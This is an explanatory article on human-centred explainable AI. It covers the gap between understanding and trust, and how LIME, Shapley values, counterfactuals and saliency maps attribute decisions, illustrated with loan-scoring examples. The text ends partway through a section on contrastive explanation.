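# Human-centric explainable AI and whether understanding a model justifies trusting it

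## What explainable AI is and what it promises its users

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers in its human-centred branch start from who receives the explanation, why they need it and what they will do with it. The field grew because many of the most accurate AI systems learn from data and give no readable account of how they reach a result. Hospitals, banks and armies use such systems or want to. The field's central hope is that a person who can see what caused a decision will know when to trust the system.

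Upol Ehsan, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, encountered a case where that hope failed. In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan describes a technology company that had built an AI system to help security analysts manage firewalls, which control the connections into a network. When people open connection points, called ports, and forget to close them, the open ports pile up and become a security risk. The system was accurate and gave technical explanations of its decisions, but the analysts hardly used it.

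The team's director suspected that the system needed better models and better explanations. Ehsan interviewed, surveyed and observed the people involved, and found that a human would take the blame for the system's mistakes, while the analysts had no legitimate way to contest its recommendations, so it was safer for them to ignore it. A record of how colleagues had handled similar recommendations, showing who did what, when and why, won the analysts over. Ehsan calls this social transparency and reports that use rose steeply once it was in place. This is a consultant's account of a successful job, with no company name and no figures, and heavier use does not prove that the analysts made better decisions. Still, the case makes it hard to assume that an accurate system with explanations will win its users over.

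*Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) presents a related scenario, based on incidents that interviewees described. A seller checks a pricing tool's explanations, finds them sound, bids the recommended price and loses the client to a competitor. The seller may have lost because of something the model had no data on, such as a cut in the client's budget.

### Why a trained model is opaque

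AI's opacity is partly a result of its success, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US military's research agency. Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could print the steps they had taken as the basis for an explanation. But these systems were expensive to build and broke down easily in messy real conditions, and machine learning overtook them.

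In machine learning, a developer chooses a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing the decision rules by hand. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a large set of past cases. The finished model may predict very well, but nobody chose what any single parameter should stand for, so a developer who can read every one of them may still be unable to say why a particular input led to a particular output.

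Size makes this worse. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) points out that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have hundreds of billions of parameters that act together to choose each next word. The companies that run the best-known models do not let outsiders inspect the parameters, and Ehsan and Riedl doubt that access would help most users anyway. They ask how knowing what makes neuron number 2142 activate would help a schoolboy with his homework. He might still want help judging the chatbot's answers, as their own test in 2023 shows. When they asked ChatGPT to summarize a paper they had written, it invented the authors' names and added a third dimension to a framework that had two. The extra dimension was so believable that one of the paper's authors almost missed the error.

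Specialists can learn more from a model's internals than non-specialists can, but they are far from explaining them fully. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that the field still lacks a fundamental understanding of why AI models produce the outputs they do.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced a particular output or how it generally behaves. Ehsan and Riedl define it more briefly as an answer to a why-question, but neither definition is official. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve.

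The most direct way to get an explanation is to build a model that people can read, which researchers call an interpretable model. The standard example is a small decision tree. It might check whether income is above one figure and then whether debts are below another, and anyone can trace the path to the result. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a trained model that nobody can read directly.

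DARPA's call assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, treat this as a tendency with many exceptions. They note that interpretable models can come close to opaque ones in accuracy when the data are well structured and the inputs have clear meanings. Loan applications fit that description fairly well, but chatbot conversations do not. Nobody knows how to build an interpretable equivalent of a language model, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

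Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as one refused loan. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, such as how heavily it usually counts debt against applicants. A bank's auditor with a good global explanation could still be unable to tell one customer why the model turned them down.

The most important distinction for trust is between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A system can produce plausible explanations that are not faithful. In earlier work, Ehsan and colleagues trained a neural network on explanations people had given, so that it could give a plain-English reason for an AI agent's action as if a human had taken that action. They then tested whether people found the reasons plausible.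 The reasons may well be useful, but this training does not tie them to the computation that produced the action.

Most other post-hoc methods start from the model's own behaviour but simplify it. Liao and Varshney warn that the simplified version will leave out some unusual cases and may misdescribe what the model computes. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 23.5% said they had either not evaluated faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model, or had assumed it.

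### Who needs to know what

Liao and Varshney define explainable AI as any technical means of making AI understandable to people. This includes readable models, post-hoc methods, and facts about a model's training data, error rate and uncertainty about a given case. On this view, explainability depends on what the user knows and wants as well as on the model. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) takes the same approach, putting users and their wishes at the centre of the design process.

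Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each loan applicant's risk of default. One applicant earns $40,000 a year, owes $15,000 and has been in the same job for twelve months. The model estimates a 30% risk of default. The bank's limit is 20%, so it refuses the loan.

The developer who built the model wants to find faults in it. One refusal is of little use for that, so the developer needs to compare explanations across many cases to see whether the model has picked up a pattern that makes no sense. The loan officer has to decide whether to let this refusal stand, and it helps to know the reasons for it and how often the model errs on similar people. The applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, or what grounds there are to object. European data protection law recognises part of this need by requiring that people affected by automated decisions receive "meaningful information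 about the logic involved". According to Liao and Varshney, a doctor using a model that scores patients' risks wants an overview when first learning the system, and later the reasoning about a particular patient.

To sort such needs, Liao and other colleagues interviewed 20 designers and collected more than 50 questions that users ask across 16 AI applications. The loan officer's question is a "Why" question. One common answer is a feature attribution, which gives each input, such as the applicant's debts or short time in the job, a number for its share in the output. The applicant's question is what the researchers call a "How to be that" question. A counterfactual explanation answers it by stating what would have had to be different in the input for the model to decide otherwise. For example, with debts of $9,000, the model would have put the risk below 20%.

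The officer's answer may be useless to the applicant, because the input that contributed most to the decision could be one that nobody can change. A counterfactual has the same weakness if it is generated carelessly. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that is perfectly faithful to the model but requires a change of age.

### What DARPA set out to achieve

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and published the call in August 2016. The research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). The programme aimed to help end users who depend on an AI system's output to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One of the agency's examples was an intelligence analyst who receives a stream of alerts from an algorithm, many of them false alarms, and must choose which to pursue.

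Gunning and Aha (2019) write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a user should be able to find out why the system did something and why it did not do something else, when it succeeds and when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Eleven teams built systems intended to answer these questions, while another studied the psychology of explanation. Programme manager Matt Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that 12,700 people took part in the user studies.

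DARPA's aim depends on what it means to trust a system "appropriately". Trust is a person's belief that a system will do what is expected of it, held while something is at risk. Trustworthiness is the system's actual capability to do what is expected. Trust is appropriate, roughly, when it matches the system's trustworthiness, though philosophers and computer scientists have given stricter conditions for when trust is warranted. A good explanation of a bad model should therefore make people trust the model less. Practitioners do not always describe the goal that way. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% of them named "enhancing trust" as an aim of their explanations.

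Reliance means acting on a system's output, so an observer can see it without asking anyone what they believe. An officer with forty files to clear by evening may follow the model's refusals despite having little trust in it, while another may trust it but have orders to review every case by hand. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) warns against treating trust and reliance as synonyms, since explanations can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

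Explainable AI promises that understanding a system's decisions will itself bring a person's trust in the system to the right level. Trust does not always need understanding, though. *Social Explainability of AI* observes that most people board planes with little idea of how they work, because they trust the authorities that regulate aviation.

### Four links

That promise is a chain, and it can break at any link.

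1. The method finds what caused the decision. A rough approximation might point to the applicant's debts when the model had in fact reacted to the twelve months in the job.
2. The person grasps those causes. A faithful table of numbers may mean nothing to the applicant, and, as the researchers behind *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) note, a faithful explanation may still leave no room for a follow-up question. People can also believe they understand when they do not, which is why Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, recommend measuring perceived and actual understanding separately.
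3. The person's trust changes as a result. The firewall analysts had their explanations and stayed away, for reasons to do with blame that a better description of the algorithm would not have removed.
4. The change matches what the system deserves. A loan officer might read a few clear explanations, conclude that the model is sound and stop questioning its refusals, including the wrong ones.

DARPA researchers Gunning and Aha present a similar sequence, in which an explanation shapes the user's mental picture of the system, that picture helps or hinders the user's work, and this leads to trust that may be appropriate or inappropriate. A rise in trust therefore does not by itself show that an explanation has succeeded. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies, but this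 correlation does not show whether the systems deserved the trust.

Machine-learning researchers test whether explanations are faithful to the model more often than they test them with users. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. The count left out conferences on human-computer interaction, a field whose researchers run user studies more often.

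## How explanation methods assign a decision to its causes

The bank in the earlier example refused a loan because its model put the applicant's risk of default at 30%. The applicant's $15,000 of debts or twelve months in the job may have produced that figure. A causal attribution assigns a decision to its causes, and the usual test is to change one of them and see whether the decision changes too.

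The causes of the model's estimate are easy to confuse with the causes of a default. The model may assign a higher risk to applicants with short job histories because past borrowers like them defaulted more often. But staying in the job another year might not improve the applicant's ability to repay. Unstable industries, for example, could produce both short job histories and missed payments. In that case, the applicant's twelve months in the job raised the model's estimate but would play no part in any default.

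*CAS* (2026), a proposal for a causal attribution score, gives a formula for each question. The two best-known attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, explain the quantity

f(x) − f_base

which is the model's output for a person with inputs x, minus a reference output such as the average. A question about the world has another target:

E[ Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x ]

Here Y is the real outcome, such as whether the borrower repays. The formula is the expected difference in Y, among people like this one, if somebody set certain facts to a₁ instead of a₀. Estimating this difference requires an experiment, or data plus strong assumptions, because the model alone is not enough. One such assumption is that borrowers with similar records do not differ in some unrecorded way that also affects repayment.

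Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers in explainable AI generally use "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works, though a user may easily mistake one for the other.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

A model can be too complex to understand as a whole and still behave simply near a single case, much as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses this idea in a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.

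1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in an email or patches of an image.
2. Make many variants of the case by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the outputs.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a handful of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

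In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity and L is the mismatch between f and g near the case x. The mismatch is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a variant, z′ is the list of parts it keeps, and D is the variant's distance from the original. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weights fall as D grows, and so how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers.

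Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of its dataset and would probably fail on posts from elsewhere. Attribution is most useful in cases like this, where it exposes a fault that the accuracy figure does not show. A sceptic could check the result by deleting the words and running the classifier again.

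Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the sepia is in all of them. And if the model's behaviour is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear explanation will fit it.

Afroogh and colleagues hold that a simplified second model is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That seems too strong for LIME, because one can measure how well LIME's linear model matches the original model's outputs on the variants. But a good match shows only that the linear model predicts those outputs near the case being explained, not that the original model computes them in the same way. Because the variants are sampled randomly, a new set can also produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation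 involves uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Shapley values: dividing the output among the inputs

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his method to machine learning under the name SHAP. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls the Shapley value the "de facto standard" for dealing with opaque models.

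The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output. Start with no inputs known, so that the best guess is the average output. Then reveal the inputs one at a time and credit each with the change it makes to the expected output. The credit depends on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For n inputs, the share of input i is

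φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

The main argument for the method is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee set three conditions: the shares must add up to the difference between the output and the average output, which they call local accuracy; a missing input must get nothing; and if a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's share must not fall. They argued that only Shapley values meet all three. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis that corrects parts of their argument, proves uniqueness with an added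 symmetry condition, roughly that inputs which contribute equally receive equal shares.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is slow. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast exact method is known. In practice, software estimates the values. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimators is a version of LIME that replaces the rule-of-thumb weights with weights that make the coefficients equal Shapley values.

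### A worked example with two answers

The uniqueness theorem does not settle how to calculate v(S). A model cannot run with some of its inputs blank, so the calculation has to fill them in. The following case, adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), shows how much the result depends on how those inputs are filled in.

A loan model receives income (A) and postcode (B), each coded as 0 or 1. It outputs 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", and it uses only income, so f(A, B) = A. In the data, half the people have 1 for both inputs and the other half have 0 for both. Our applicant has 1 for both, so the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between income and postcode.

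The observational version fills in a missing input from the data's correlations. If we know only that B = 1, then A must also be 1, because everyone in the data with that postcode has a high income. The interventional version sets B to 1 and draws A from the whole population, as if postcode and income were independent.

| Inputs known | Expected output, observational | Expected output, interventional |
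|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs there are only two orders. In the observational version:

- Income first: A gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, then B gets 1 − 1 = 0.
- Postcode first: B gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, then A gets 1 − 1 = 0.
- Averages: A gets (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 and B gets (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25.

In the interventional version:

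- Income first: A gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, then B gets 1 − 1 = 0.
- Postcode first: B gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, then A gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- Averages: A gets (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5 and B gets (0 + 0) / 2 = 0.

Both pairs add up to 0.5, and both are valid Shapley values. But the postcode did not cause the model's decision, because the model still approves the loan if B changes to 0 and A stays at 1. The observational version gives the postcode 0.25 because postcode predicts income well in the data, although that relationship has no effect on the model's output.

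Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model. They separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers that somebody enters into the algorithm. Income and postcode may be tied together in life in all sorts of ways, but a clerk can type in a different postcode without touching the income figure. The effect of entering chosen values is

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

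where Y is now the model's output and "do" marks a value that someone has set, as opposed to one they have merely observed. The right-hand side involves only the model and the ordinary distribution of the other inputs. Nobody needs a theory of how postcodes and incomes influence each other.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the observational way, but because that was hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the inputs as independent. Their software was therefore already calculating the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from changing the software to match the definition.

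In one experiment, they drew four measurements at random from a smartphone dataset, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared both versions with the "true" attribution. They repeated this a thousand times, and the interventional version did better. But for a linear model, the formula they took as the truth is exactly what the interventional version gives when computed without error. The experiment shows that the observational version gives different numbers, which matters if you already accept the argument about clerks and postcodes.

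*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) suggests choosing between interventional and observational values according to the purpose of the explanation. Loan applicants want to know why the model made its prediction, and interventional values were the better guide to changing that prediction. A biologist may instead train a model to find out which genes matter. If several genes rise and fall together, the model may use one and drop the rest, and in that case observational values recovered more of the truly relevant genes.

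The interventional version also has a drawback, because it can run the model on unrealistic inputs. To get the 0.5 for "B = 1" in the table, we had to include people with a low income and a high-income postcode, who don't appear in the data. The formula f(A, B) = A still works for them, but a neural network trained without any such examples might output anything.

I still expect the interventional version to be safer for a refused applicant because, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, only that version guarantees a zero for an input the model does not use.

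The postcode could still affect income in the real world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which accounts for how the real characteristics affect one another and splits each share into a direct and an indirect part. Suppose that moving to the better postcode gave people access to better jobs and always raised their income to 1. Setting B to 1 would then also set A to 1, and the postcode would get 0.25, all of it indirect. If instead income determines where people can afford to live, moving would not change their income, and the postcode would get 0. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case is true.

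### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the decision

An applicant may care less about shares than about what would have led to a yes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering that with counterfactual explanations, which change some inputs with everything else held constant. To find the changes, a computer searches for a new input x′ that solves

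min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the gap between the model's output and the desired output y′. The second is the distance between the new input and the real one. The search raises λ step by step, which puts more weight on reaching the desired output, until the model's output is close enough to y′.

Take a bank that scores applicants by the formula

score = 0.5 × income − debt

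with both amounts in thousands of dollars and a pass mark of 10. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 8 scores 15 − 8 = 7, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant is 3 points short. Raising the income to 36 gives 18 − 8 = 10, which is a pass. Cutting the debt to 5 gives 15 − 5 = 10, also a pass. "The bank refused because the income was below 36" and "the bank refused because the debt was above 5" are different explanations, and both are true. So are countless mixtures, such as an income of 33 with debts of 6.5.

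Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance. In plain dollars, cutting debt by 3 beats raising income by 6. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people, using a measure called the median absolute deviation:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

If incomes typically vary by 12 and debts by 3, the income change has a distance of 6/12 = 0.5 and the debt change a distance of 3/3 = 1. The income change now has the smaller distance, so it becomes the explanation. Whoever sets the distance measure in effect chooses which explanation the applicant gets, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals.

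They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, and then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to the two values in the data, the results included implausible earlier grade averages, such as 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. The measure above produced sensible statements that changed only the exam score and, for the two black students in the sample, their race. One of those students would have had an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. These statements showed that race affected the network's predictions without requiring anyone to examine its internal workings.

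Wachter and colleagues use no causal model of the world because they think accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. As a result, their explanations may assume that everything else stays constant when in practice it can't. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also resets their time in the job, and a model that uses both income and time in the job could reject them again.

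The scoring formula also lets us compare the methods on a single refusal. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40 and debts of 6, and so scores 14.

| Method | Question about the model | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Local linear fit, as in LIME | How does the score respond to small changes? | +0.5 per $1,000 of income, −1 per $1,000 of debt |
| Interventional Shapley values | Why is the score 7 and not the average of 14? | Income −5, debt −2 |
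| Counterfactual explanation | What would have turned the refusal into a pass? | $6,000 more income, or $3,000 less debt |

Although every answer is correct, someone who read only the Shapley values might tell the applicant to ignore the debt, when paying off $3,000 would be enough to pass the test. None of the answers is about the risk of default, either. An applicant who clears the debt with an unrecorded loan will pass the test but be no more likely to repay.

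### Intervening on what happens inside the model

All of these methods treat the model as a box with inputs and an output. Researchers who can open the box can also change a number partway through the calculation and let the rest run as usual.

Imagine the scoring formula as a tiny network with two internal units. Unit u computes 0.5 × income, unit w passes on the debt, and the output is u − w. For the refused applicant, u is 15 and w is 8. A second applicant, with an income of 40 and debts of 9, has a u of 20 and a w of 9 and passes with 11. Now run the refused applicant again, but overwrite u with the second applicant's 20. The score becomes 20 − 8 = 12, a pass. Overwrite w with 9 instead and the score is 15 − 9 = 6, still a refusal. The difference between the two decisions runs through u. In symbols, the effect of the first change is

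f(x; do(u = 20)) − f(x) = 12 − 7 = 5

Intervening on a model's components is a principle of mechanistic interpretability, which Afroogh and colleagues define as the attempt to identify how a model's individual components work together to produce its predictions. Researchers also apply it to language models. It gives strong evidence about the computation because the researcher manipulates the computation itself rather than a simplified copy. It is much harder to use in a real network, where nobody has labelled the units and one unit may take part in many calculations. An overwritten value can also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. A finding about a numbered unit also does little to help the applicant, as Ehsan and Riedl's example of the schoolboy and neuron number 2142 suggests.

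Looking at the intermediate steps can nevertheless settle questions that looking only at inputs and outputs cannot. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, but the bank turns her down without checking it, so her credit plays no part in the decision.

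Shapley values don't show that either of two inputs was enough on its own to produce a decision. Suppose a bank approves only men with good credit, so it rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. Half of all applicants are men and half have good credit, with no link between the two, so the bank approves a quarter of applicants. Learning either that Alice is a woman or that her credit is bad lowers the expected output from 0.25 to 0, and learning the other fact then changes nothing. Shapley values average over both orders, so each input gets −0.125. Changing one input at a time doesn't show that either was enough, because the bank would also have rejected a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit.

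A second bank could check credit first and reject anyone with bad credit before looking at gender. It would make exactly the same decisions as the Old Boys' Club Bank, but Alice's credit would be the cause of her rejection. No method that sees only inputs and outputs can tell the two banks apart. This problem is more basic than SHAP's reliance on correlation, which Urbaniak and colleagues blame, because the calculation above involves no correlation.

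Urbaniak and colleagues base their solution on actual causality, a branch of philosophy and computer science. In Alice's case, the test holds fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, since she never had one, and then changes her gender. A man who had not failed a credit check would have got the loan, so her gender was the cause of her rejection. Existing versions of this test give only a yes or no and become too slow beyond toy examples. Urbaniak and colleagues instead compute a graded score by averaging over many choices of what to hold fixed, using random sampling to estimate the average. The score agreed with the established theory on all ten checks in an artificial test model, and they have also run the method on a deployed property-valuation model trained on millions of data points.

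The method needs a causal model of the process, including the intermediate steps. Different mechanisms can fit the same data equally well, so the data alone may not show which model is right. The model is fairly easy to specify when a bank has a written procedure, but building it is most of the work in explaining why people default.

### Checking whether a map depends on the model

For image classifiers, attributions usually take the form of a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Other methods refine the gradient to produce cleaner maps, but people can trust a map too readily because it neatly outlines the bird in a photograph.

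In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether such maps depend on the model. In the first, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly in both tests.

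Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. Their maps hardly changed even when the network's parameters were entirely random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The signs of its values were scrambled as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird in the map.

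Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images had distorted the random-parameter test. If a picture contains a single handwritten digit on a blank background, a good map highlights the digit, but an untrained network's map may well highlight it too. They designed tasks in which the correct area to highlight differed from the obvious object. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the relevant photograph, while the untrained network's maps highlighted both. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient.

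Guided Backpropagation therefore does depend on the model in some cases. But for an ordinary photograph of one object, it would produce much the same map whether or not the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Researchers still use it as a minimum requirement, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for its own maps.

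### What an attribution cannot tell you about a change

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The paper proves that this kind of inference is unsafe in general.

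The result covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when the inputs do not interact in the model, each input gets the number it would get on its own.

The problem comes from completeness. Suppose a model uses only income, puts an applicant's risk at 30%, and has an average output of 20%. Completeness requires the method to attribute the whole difference, +10 points, to income. The attribution is the same whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the estimated risk, because it depends only on the model's output for this applicant and its average output, not on the slope at this applicant's income.

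The general proof extends this. Take any behaviour near the case and any attribution you like. One can then bend the model further away, where the change affects the average but not the local behaviour, until the method returns that attribution. Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as a risk that rises with income and one that falls. Sensitivity is the user's worst-case chance of spotting one kind, and specificity the worst-case chance of spotting the other. The theorem says that

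specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin.

The theorem assumes a flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, so it does not apply to linear models. In the table above, income had a Shapley value of −5 for someone whose income was 10 below average, and dividing −5 by −10 gives the true weight of 0.5. A curved model has no single weight to recover.

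The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models may be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They checked whether attributions could show which way to change an input, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which depend only on the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

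A better defence is that SHAP is meant to divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, which it does correctly, and was never meant to predict the effect of changing an input. Someone who wants to know that effect can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That many runs would take little computation for a loan model, and a counterfactual search applies the same idea with fewer runs.

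Other critics want to repair the Shapley approach. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs simple models for which SHAP's scores are misleading, and notes that the software is still growing in popularity. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) traces such failures to the usual choice of v(S), which also produced the two answers for the postcode, rather than to Shapley's rule for dividing credit. It proposes a logic-based v(S) that avoids the failures reported so far.

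### When retraining changes the explanation

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still depend on chance, because training involves random choices. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely more on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are closely correlated. Over 20 training runs on the same data, SHAP can rank income as the top factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. A lender that had to state its main reason for refusing applicants would give a different one depending on the random seed.

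They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can at once reflect each model accurately, stay the same across training runs and put every input in order. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the attributions and reporting a tie where the inputs cannot be separated.

The averaged ranking is a sound guide to what the data support, but it explains the refusal less well, because the refusal came from the one model the bank used. If that model relied on the debt ratio, the debt ratio counted against the applicant, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied on income.

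## What people read into an explanation

Suppose the bank's software has correctly identified what moved the model's estimate, and the applicant receives the result. The applicant will interpret it using habits formed over a lifetime of explaining things to other people. Psychologists and philosophers have studied these habits for decades. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed their findings for AI researchers, most of whom, Miller believed, did not know them. Liao and Varshney credit the survey, which appeared in a journal in 2019, with bringing this work to the field's attention.

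### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. They mean "Why P rather than Q?" even if they say only "Why P?" *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and two colleagues, calls this perhaps the most important result in the literature. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil.

The right answer to a "why" question depends on the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give the example of Elmo drinking water. Thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, while his hatred of tea explains why he chose water over tea, and neither reason answers the other question.

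A refused applicant who asks "Why?" could be comparing the refusal with an approval, with a neighbour who earns the same and got the loan, or with last year, when the same bank approved them. Explanation methods also compare a case with something else, called a foil, though their output rarely states it. Shapley values compare the applicant with the average case, a counterfactual explanation compares the refusal with an approval, and LIME compares the input with all the variants it generates, many of which are not normal text. An applicant who wants to know what stood between them and an approval doesn't learn that from Shapley values, which accurately explain a different comparison.

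Lipton pointed out that to answer a contrastive question, an explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases, not every cause of the event. Medical explanations are often contrastive. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants writing their own explanations frequently ruled out other diagnoses.

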